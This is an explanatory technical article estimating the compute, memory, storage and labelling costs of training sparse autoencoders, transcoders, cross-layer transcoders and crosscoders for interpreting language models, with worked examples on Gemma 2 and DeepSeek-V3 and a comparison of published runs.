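# The cost of scaling sparse autoencoders and transcoders to frontier models

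## What is trained, and how to calculate its cost

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are separate neural networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, to break that activity into parts people can understand. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output by examining its insides. Training them does not change the language model. Each one takes the numbers the model produces while processing text and re-expresses them as a short list of active features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as Polish surnames or the start of an acronym. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

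Dictionaries take a lot of compute to train because they can have more parameters (adjustable numbers) than the language model they describe, and because following a computation from input to output requires features at every layer. Depending on the design, training can take from about 1% to roughly 100% of the compute used to train the language model.

### Why researchers do not simply read the neurons

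A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The length of this list is the model's width. Most layers contain an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

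An MLP consists of neurons, so they are the obvious thing to study, but a neuron usually doesn't stand for a single concept. It would be convenient if each one did, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have the same problem. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for some 307,000 neurons in the older GPT-2, but according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases.

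The leading explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks trained on synthetic data. When the features were always active, a network with five features and two dimensions represented the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them, using directions that were no longer at right angles. Because these directions overlap, an active feature also produces a weak signal along its neighbours' directions, and the network needs a nonlinear step to filter out this interference. The interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so the benefit of representing more features should outweigh the interference in a language model.

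A neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. A model could have no more features than dimensions but represent them in directions that don't line up with its neurons, so that every neuron mixes a few features. The difference affects the budget because, without superposition, a rotation of the activation would recover the features, and a dictionary as large as the model's width would be enough. Under superposition, the dictionary has to be larger than the width, and nobody knows how much larger. Laboratories have tried dictionaries with thousands of features per dimension.

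### The four architectures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation from a few active features. Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $F$ features. The SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and that row determines how strongly the feature responds to $x$. ReLU sets negative responses to zero. The result $z$ is a list of $F$ numbers, nearly all of them zero in a trained SAE. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, and the SAE adds up the columns of the active features, each scaled by its activation, to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

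$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the sum of the feature activations, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a lower L0 (the average number of features active per token) and a worse reconstruction. Many later SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which zeroes every response below a learned threshold, or with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest responses.

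The current wave of SAE work on language models began when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

An SAE describes what is in an activation. It does not describe how the model computed it. Between the features before an MLP and the features after it lies the MLP itself, with thousands of neurons and a nonlinearity for each. A transcoder gets around this by predicting the MLP's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the SAE's equations unchanged and alter only the target in the loss:

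$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where $x$ is now the MLP's input and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ the transcoder's output. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is a simple product. One factor is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the text. The other is the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, which is the same for every text. Researchers can therefore read part of the circuit straight from the weights.

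Per-layer transcoders have an awkward habit of finding the same concept again at layer after layer, which clutters any diagram of the computation. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, lets a feature read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell}$ stands for the feature activations at layer $\ell$, the CLT reconstructs the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ as

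$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

All layers train together on one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

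Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so the penalty comes closer to counting active features than the plain sum does. The double superscript on $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is important for cost because it means that every feature needs a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

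A crosscoder is an SAE for several layers (or several models) at once. Each feature reads from all of them and helps to rebuild all of them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} .$$

The loss sums the reconstruction errors over the layers and adds a sparsity penalty, which usually weights each feature's activation by the size of its decoder vectors. A concept that persists through the whole model needs only one feature, but that feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer.

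### From parameters to operations

Training a dense network takes about

$$6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

floating-point operations. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many again. For an SAE, five would be nearer the mark than six, because training never needs the gradient with respect to the input activation. SAE costs from the formula are therefore up to a fifth too high.

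Calculating the cost then mostly means counting parameters. In the table, $F$ is the total number of features across all layers, $d$ is the model's width, and $L$ is its number of layers. The table omits the bias terms because they are small.

| Architecture | Vectors per feature | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1 encoder, 1 decoder | $2dF$ |
| Per-layer transcoder | 1 encoder, 1 decoder | $2dF$ |
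| CLT | 1 encoder, about $L/2$ decoders | $dF(1 + L/2)$ |
| Crosscoder over all layers | $L$ encoders, $L$ decoders | $2LdF$ |

The $L/2$ is the average number of decoder vectors per CLT feature. A feature at the first layer has $L$ of them and a feature at the last layer has one, so if features are spread evenly over the layers, the average is $(L+1)/2$, or about $L/2$ in a deep model.

The formulas give the cost of training a dictionary of a given size, but not the size needed to reach a given level of performance. Ameisen and colleagues found that a CLT needs far fewer features than per-layer transcoders to perform equally well, and that at equal training cost it did better on some measures and about as well on others. The table therefore doesn't show that a CLT is always worse value.

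The CLT formula, though rough, comes within 3% of the compute estimates that Ameisen and colleagues published for CLTs on two models from Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, so a CLT with 2 million features would have $2{,}304 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 14$, or about 64.5 billion, parameters. The formula gives $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations to train it on 1 billion tokens. The published estimate is $3.8 \times 10^{20}$, or roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at half its peak speed. For Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers and a width of 3,584, they assume 5 million features and 3 billion tokens. The formula gives $7.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and the published estimate is $6.9 \times 10^{21}$, which they convert to 3,844 H100-hours.

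For both models, training the CLT would take less than 2% of the compute used to train the model itself. Google trained the smaller model, which has 2.6 billion parameters including embeddings, on 2 trillion tokens. That took about $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and the CLT would take 1.2% of that. The larger model has 9.2 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and its CLT would take 1.6% of that. Both models learned from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, whose compute is missing from these totals, so the true shares are somewhat lower.

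### A large example: DeepSeek-V3

The figures of one or two per cent are for small models with modest dictionaries. For a large model, we can use DeepSeek-V3, which is two years old and well behind the frontier, but whose developer published the numbers that the formulas need. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters, but only the 37 billion that are active for a given token are used in the computation. Pre-training therefore took about $6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} = 3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

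The dictionary sizes and token counts below come from real runs on other models. An OpenAI SAE on GPT-4 had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens, and Anthropic's largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on 16 billion tokens. The rest of the table is calculated from the formulas above and assumes dense training, which calculates every feature for every token. The resulting costs are estimates, not figures reported by DeepSeek or any other laboratory.

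| Dictionary on DeepSeek-V3 | Total features | Tokens | Parameters | Operations | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE at one layer | 16 million | 40 billion | 229 billion | $5.5 \times 10^{22}$ | 1.7% |
| SAEs at all 61 layers | 976 million | 40 billion | 14 trillion | $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ | about 100% |
| Per-layer transcoders | 30 million | 16 billion | 430 billion | $4.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 1.3% |
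| CLT | 30 million | 16 billion | 6.8 trillion | $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 20% |
| Crosscoder over all layers | 30 million | 16 billion | 26 trillion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 77% |

The one-layer SAE has six times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 uses on a token. Training it still takes much less compute than pre-training the model, because it uses only one token for every 370 used in pre-training. Training an SAE on each of the model's 61 layers multiplies the compute by 61, bringing the total to about as much as pre-training.

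The full set of SAEs costs five times as much as the CLT because it has 33 times as many features and trains on two and a half times as many tokens. Per feature per token, the CLT costs almost 16 times as much as the SAEs. Comparing the total costs of two published dictionaries therefore doesn't show which architecture is more expensive unless those costs are adjusted for the number of features and tokens.

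The dollar costs are less alarming than the percentages. DeepSeek-AI reports that pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.3 million at its assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. At the same price per operation, the one-layer SAE would cost about $90,000, the CLT a little over $1 million, and the full set of SAEs $5.4 million. None of these figures includes earlier research and trial runs, and a team that has never trained a CLT will probably need several attempts.

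Does the share get worse as models grow? Not necessarily. An ordinary transformer has about $12Ld^2$ parameters, and a CLT has about $dFL/2$. Dividing one by the other, the number of layers cancels:

$$\frac{\text{CLT cost}}{\text{model cost}} \approx \frac{F}{24\,d} \times \frac{\text{CLT tokens}}{\text{model tokens}} .$$

For DeepSeek-V3 this shortcut gives 19%, close to the full calculation, because the model's active parameter count happens to be close to $12Ld^2$. The shortcut is only a rough guide for other mixtures of experts. The share stays constant if the number of features grows in proportion to the width and the two token counts grow in proportion to each other. It rises if a more capable model needs disproportionately more features. That may well be the case, since a more capable model presumably has more concepts to represent, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

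### Storage, memory and bandwidth

Operations are only part of the bill. A CLT needs the activations of every layer for every training token, and Ameisen and colleagues save them to disk before training starts. At two bytes per number, the input activations take up

$$\text{tokens} \times L \times d \times 2 \text{ bytes}.$$

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, using 300 million tokens. They report the result in *CLT-Forge*, which presents an open-source library for training CLTs. The formula gives 19.7 terabytes for this run, close to the roughly 20 they report. For the DeepSeek-V3 example, the formula gives 14 petabytes, about 700 times as much. The MLP outputs that the CLT has to predict would take another 14 petabytes if they were also stored uncompressed.

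Producing the activations costs little by comparison. A forward pass takes two operations per active parameter per token, so running 16 billion tokens through DeepSeek-V3 adds about 0.04% of the model's pre-training compute. A team could generate activations during training instead of storing them on disk, which CLT-Forge supports. But it would then have to repeat the forward pass each time it reused the data, and shuffling would be harder. Ameisen and colleagues found that training on unshuffled tokens gave significantly worse results.

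Memory sets a minimum size for the cluster. The CLT in the example has 6.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. With the widely used Adam optimiser in mixed precision, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes during training, for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. The total is 108 terabytes, which would fill more than 1,300 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting activations. A small team therefore can't run the same job slowly on one machine without constantly moving parameters in and out of memory.

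The chips also have to exchange data. Ameisen and colleagues split the features across chips. Each chip computes a partial prediction, and the cluster then adds these together. In their set-up, a CLT does the same number of operations per chip as a per-layer transcoder but needs $L$ times the network bandwidth. For 61 layers that is a serious engineering problem, and a cluster that spends its time waiting for the network will not reach the 50% efficiency assumed in the Gemma 2 estimates. Sparse kernels, which skip inactive features, would reduce the number of operations and make the network an even more likely bottleneck.

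### Why the calculation fails for closed models

People would most like to have these figures for the leading closed models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the necessary inputs for their current models. Calculating the operations used to train a dictionary requires the model's width and number of layers, and expressing them as a share of the model's training compute requires knowing that compute. An outsider who reads how many million features a laboratory's dictionary has therefore can't convert that number into operations.

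In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. This upper bound covers reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pre-training, as backslashN noted on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to exceed it. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that disclosure has a competitive downside, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

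An upper limit on the model's compute gives only a lower limit on the dictionary's share, and an upper limit would be more useful to someone worried about overspending. If a CLT on one of these models took $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, as in the DeepSeek-V3 example, that would equal at least 0.65% of the model's training compute. Kaplan adds that many of the models used considerably less than $10^{26}$ operations, and for a model that used a tenth of that, the share would be 6.5%. The $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ figure also depends on DeepSeek-V3's width and depth, which are public, while Claude's are not.

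## What published runs have cost, and ways to spend less

Laboratories often report how many features a dictionary has but rarely how much compute they used to train it. Only two of the six projects in the table below have a figure for compute or GPU time.

The two largest SAEs on closed models each cover a single layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's 2024 run on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Google DeepMind covered whole models, but smaller ones. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes more than 400 SAEs trained on Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3 and adds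 transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs to the SAEs. The table's other two rows are CLTs, one from Ameisen and colleagues and one from Draye and colleagues.

| Model and dictionary | Layers covered | Features | Training tokens | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs (2024) | 1 | 1, 4 and 34 million | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| GPT-4, SAE (2024) | 1 | 16 million | 40 billion | Unpublished |
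| Gemma 2, Gemma Scope SAEs (2024) | All in 2B and 9B, 3 in 27B | Over 30 million in total | 4–16 billion per SAE | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; about 20 pebibytes stored |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, CLT (2025) | All | 30 million | About 16 billion | Unpublished |
| Gemma 3, Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | SAEs and transcoders at all layers up to 27B; CLTs for 270M and 1B only | Up to 1 million per dictionary | Unpublished | Compute unpublished; about 110 petabytes stored |
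| Llama-3.2-1B, CLT (2026) | All 16 | 1 million | 300 million | 17 hours on eight H100s |

Two estimates of the compute used to train Gemma Scope agree closely. One is a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so a fifth is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$. The other, from Google DeepMind's announcement (2024), is about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, or $6.6 \times 10^{22}$. At the price per operation used earlier for DeepSeek-V3, this would cost about $100,000. Google probably paid more, because it trained in 32-bit precision and mostly on older chips.

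Most of that compute seems to have gone into training several versions of each SAE with different values of L0. By the compute formula, training one SAE for each combination of layer and dictionary size in Gemma Scope would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Lieberum and colleagues released over 2,000 SAEs, or nearly five per combination, which brings the estimate to between 5 and 6 times $10^{22}$. A team that knew in advance which L0 it wanted could have used about a fifth as much compute.

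Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters, but doesn't report the compute used. Storage was about five times that of the first release. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from Google DeepMind, lists CLTs only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues don't explain why they stopped there, but they call multi-layer dictionaries much more costly to train. The parameter formula implies that each CLT feature would need about eleven times as many parameters on the 27B model as on the 1B model, because the larger model is wider and deeper.

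### Why nobody has trained a complete dictionary

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. To see what determines whether a concept gets its own feature, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They then compared whether each concept had a matching feature with how often its name appeared in the training text.

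A dictionary with N live features was more likely than not to contain a concept if the concept occurred at least roughly once in N tokens. The largest SAE had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were alive, so its threshold was around one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

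Such a dictionary also needs more data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of features, and compute grows with the square of the number of features. OpenAI's GPT-4 run used 2,500 tokens per feature. At that ratio, a billion features on one layer of DeepSeek-V3 would need 2.5 trillion tokens and about $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or 65 times the compute used to pre-train the model. Templeton and colleagues also conclude, without giving numbers, that finding every feature at every layer of Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did.

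This argument applies only to dedicated features, but a dictionary can also represent a concept by combining features. A feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAE's training text or in the model's, because the two closely resembled each other. If the SAE's text matters, a team interested in a subject such as virology could train the SAE on more virology text instead of building a billion features.

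### OpenAI's scaling laws

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as SAEs grow. They scale the error so that always guessing the average activation scores 1. For GPT-4, the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute follows

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pre-training compute. The exponent is very small. Ten times the compute removes only about 18% of the error above the floor of 0.09, and halving that part takes nearly 4,000 times the compute. Gao and colleagues have reservations about using this law to plan a run, since people train SAEs to get features and a larger dictionary can reach a lower error without having better ones.

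Their other law describes SAEs trained until they stop improving. With $n$ features in total and $k$ active on each token,

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

Only the first term depends on the size of the dictionary. With 32 active features it shrinks as $n^{-0.16}$, so doubling the dictionary removes about 11% of it. The number of tokens needed grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so doubling the dictionary slightly more than triples the compute. Gao and colleagues expect this relationship to break down, because if it continued, each feature would eventually receive almost no training signal. Even if it holds, the billion-feature SAE on DeepSeek-V3 would take about 15 times as much compute as the model's pre-training. OpenAI couldn't afford to keep training its 16-million-feature SAE until it stopped improving.

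Within the GPT-4 family, larger models also needed dictionaries with more features to reach the same error with the same number of active features, and adding features reduced their error less. A dictionary's share of the model's compute may therefore rise as models grow, but checking this requires the models' widths, which OpenAI hasn't published.

### Fewer layers and fewer dead features

The simplest way to spend less is to train on fewer layers. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the MLP layer and so cheaper. Gemma Scope 2 has crosscoders that cover four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. On the earlier DeepSeek-V3 estimates, covering 4 layers instead of 61 would reduce the crosscoder's cost from 77% of pre-training to about 5%. A team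 that wants to trace circuits can't save this way, because it needs features at every layer.

Dead features waste money whether SAEs are trained on one layer or many. About 65% of the features in the largest Sonnet SAE were dead, so Anthropic paid to train 34 million features and got about 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues kept dead features to 7% in their GPT-4 SAE by starting each encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector and adding a second loss term that trains dead features to predict what the live ones failed to reconstruct. The extra term adds about 10% to the compute.

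### Skipping inactive features

Sparse kernels save operations by working only on the tens or hundreds of features active on each token. A training step for an SAE has six main computations: the forward passes of the encoder and decoder, and the gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the feature activations and the input bias. Gao and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed for all of them except the encoder's forward pass, which has to stay dense because finding the active features requires computing all of them. This can reduce the computation per training step by at most a factor of six.

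CLTs stand to gain more because most of their parameters are in the decoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that the kernels could reduce compute by a factor of up to half the number of layers, which in the DeepSeek-V3 example would lower it from 20% of pre-training compute to less than 1%. They had not built the kernels. One obstacle was that the usual way of training JumpReLU thresholds also sends gradients to inactive features, though they suspected these gradients could be dropped.

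McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels for their multi-layer dictionaries. With a fixed number of features per layer, the operations in a cross-layer transcoder normally grow with the square of the number of layers, and the kernels made this growth roughly linear. Draye and colleagues found that sparse decoding is faster than dense decoding only when L0, the number of active features per token, is below a threshold. The threshold was about 20 for a dictionary with 8 times as many features as the model's width, and about 100 for one with 32 times as many. Their software therefore starts with dense decoding and switches to sparse decoding once L0 has fallen far enough.

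Once the arithmetic is reduced, memory and network traffic become the limit. The chips still have to hold every parameter and store every feature's response before the inactive ones are set to zero. OpenAI split its 16-million-feature SAE into 512 parts, and a naive implementation at that size could be ten times slower. Reducing the arithmetic doesn't reduce a CLT's network traffic either. Ameisen and colleagues suggest dividing the decoder by output dimension so that chips exchange only the active features, but they haven't tried it.

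Switch SAEs reduce the compute used by the encoder pass, which sparse kernels leave dense. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides the dictionary into small "expert" SAEs and trains a router that sends each activation to just one of them. With about a tenth of the compute, a Switch SAE on GPT-2 small often matched the error of an ordinary TopK SAE, but it needed more features to do so because different experts learned the same ones. Up to 10% of the features were near-copies of another.

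The method did well on the residual stream but worse on the outputs of MLP and attention blocks. Transcoders have to predict MLP outputs, so they may not get the same saving. The largest test by Mudide and colleagues was on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

### Reusing dictionaries and activations

A team that already has single-layer dictionaries can use them to initialize a multi-layer one. McDougall and colleagues first tried joining SAEs together, but got the same concept several times from different layers. They then went through the layers in order, and each time they selected a feature, they excluded the most similar features at later layers. Training started with a high L0 and lowered it over 50,000 steps. The features of a crosscoder trained this way stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests that the single-layer SAEs had already learned much of what the crosscoder needed.

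McDougall and colleagues say this shortens training but don't give a figure. It makes most sense for a team that wants the single-layer SAEs anyway. McDougall and colleagues took a similar shortcut for the chat versions of Gemma 3, adapting the SAEs from the pre-trained models instead of training new ones from scratch.

Activations can also be reused. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct activations, mainly on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B. SAE quality rose quickly as the number increased, then levelled off. Beyond that point, replaying old activations worked almost as well as using new ones, and it reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in most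 tests.

The saving was smallest for the largest dictionaries, at only a factor of four to eight with 128,000 features, because the number of distinct activations needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. At the largest training budget, the SAEs needed about 1,200 to 2,500 distinct activations per feature. If that ratio held for 16 million features, an SAE would need 20 to 40 billion, and OpenAI's whole run used 40 billion. Replay may save little at the scale where storage is the biggest problem. It doesn't reduce the SAE's training compute at any scale.

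Compression can also reduce storage. Draye and colleagues shrank their stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by rounding them to 8-bit numbers and using a standard compression program, though the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%.

### Lower precision

A small team can save memory by storing the optimiser's running averages with fewer bits. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire), written for the interpretability company Goodfire, compared eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages, a 262,144-feature SAE needed 45% of the usual memory and trained 1.4 times as fast.

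Lower precision hardly changed scores on 113 standard classification tasks, but reconstruction error on rare, unusually large activations was 23 times as high as with full precision. Rounding up or down at random, instead of always to the nearest value, reduced that error to about twice the full-precision level at almost no extra cost. In SAEs with learned thresholds, the same settings produced 70 active features per token instead of 17. Keeping the optimiser's averages for the thresholds in full precision largely fixed this.

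These savings, together with recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, made room for 1,048,576 features on a single H100. At the reported speed of 0.78 seconds per 4,096 tokens, training on a billion tokens would take about 53 hours. So far this shows only that the job fits on the GPU, because the run lasted 200 steps and chanind-goodfire checked quality only up to 524,288 features.

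If the same recipe worked for CLTs, each parameter would take about 6 bytes instead of 16. The CLT in the DeepSeek-V3 example would then fit on about 500 chips instead of 1,300. Nobody appears to have tried this on a large CLT.

### Predicted and actual GPU-hours

Draye and colleagues report both the size and the training time of their CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, so we can use it to check the formula. The CLT has 65,536 features at each of 16 layers and about 19 billion parameters. By the formula, training it on 300 million tokens should take $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or about 20 hours on one H100 at half its peak speed. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, about seven times the prediction.

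A single-layer SAE can realistically run at half of peak speed. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% with 131,000 features on eight of Google's chips. The CLT reached about 7%, or less if sparse decoding had already removed some of the operations. The most likely reasons for the lower speed are loading activations and moving data between chips.

At $2 per GPU-hour the whole run cost about $270, so the inefficiency hardly mattered, but it would on a large model. The DeepSeek-V3 CLT, estimated at a little over $1 million, would cost over $7 million at the same efficiency, more than the model's pre-training cost. One academic run is weak evidence of what a large laboratory would achieve, but a team planning its first CLT should budget several times the formula's estimate.

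### Shared dictionaries and the cost of labels

A team studying an open model may not need to train anything. Google DeepMind has released the weights of both Gemma Scope suites, and people can explore them in a browser on the website Neuronpedia, starting with an introduction called Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024). Neuronpedia also has tools for steering and tracing circuits. The released suites don't help with a closed model or a newly trained one. Teams that train their own sparse autoencoders or transcoders can use SAELens, the open-source library that chanind-goodfire used for the low-precision experiments.

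Tracing a circuit after training takes more compute, because it needs a backward pass through the language model for each active feature included in the graph. This can become very expensive on bigger models, so Google DeepMind suggests using transcoders with 16,000 features per layer rather than 262,000 for circuit tracing.

Features also have to be labeled after training. The pipeline built by Draye and colleagues runs perhaps 10 million tokens through the encoder and saves the passages that activate each feature most strongly. A language model then uses those passages to write a description of the feature. Ten million tokens would contain only about one example of a feature that fires once in 12 million tokens, so large dictionaries need more tokens.

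The price of the descriptions is simple to estimate:

$$\text{features} \times \text{tokens per description} \times \text{price per token}.$$

Suppose writing a label takes 2,000 tokens, mostly example passages, and the language model costs $1 per million tokens. Labelling 30 million features would cost $60,000, a small fraction of the estimated cost of training the CLT on DeepSeek-V3. Checking the labels can cost more than writing them. A label such as "the word *stop*" may fit every passage that activates a feature, even if the feature responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop". To catch this, a model has to apply the label to other text too, which Gao and colleagues found extremely expensive with GPT-4. They used a cheaper method based on matching word patterns instead. A team on a tight budget can label features only once they appear in its results.

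## Checking how much of the model the features capture

A dictionary can have millions of well-labelled features and still miss much of what the model does. Reconstruction error is the easiest thing to check because training already measures it. Templeton and colleagues report that their three Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Ameisen and colleagues measured the error of CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the same for the open model Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Layer TopK*.

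| Dictionary | Total features | Active per token (L0) | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs at one layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | Under 300 | Up to 35% |
| 18-layer model, CLT | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, CLT | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, CLT | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The SAE figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because SAEs and CLTs reconstruct different things. Haiku's CLT had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's and nearly three times as many active features, but its error was almost twice as high. Error also varies widely between layers, so a buyer should ask for the error at each layer as well as the average. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B the same number of active features, the error was under 4% in the last layer and over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

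Dead features are just as easy to count. They made up 65% of the largest Sonnet SAE, 35% of the middle one and 2% of the smallest. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some of these may be very rare rather than dead. The choice of activation function can matter more than size. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, 41% of features died with JumpReLU and 3% with TopK.

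### Running the model on its reconstruction

A small reconstruction error can still make a model's predictions much worse if it affects information the model uses. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the activation at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute.

The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the activation does so much damage that even a poor SAE gets a high score, so the compute comparison is much more informative.

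A CLT replaces the MLPs at every layer, so its errors can build up. When the largest CLT replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

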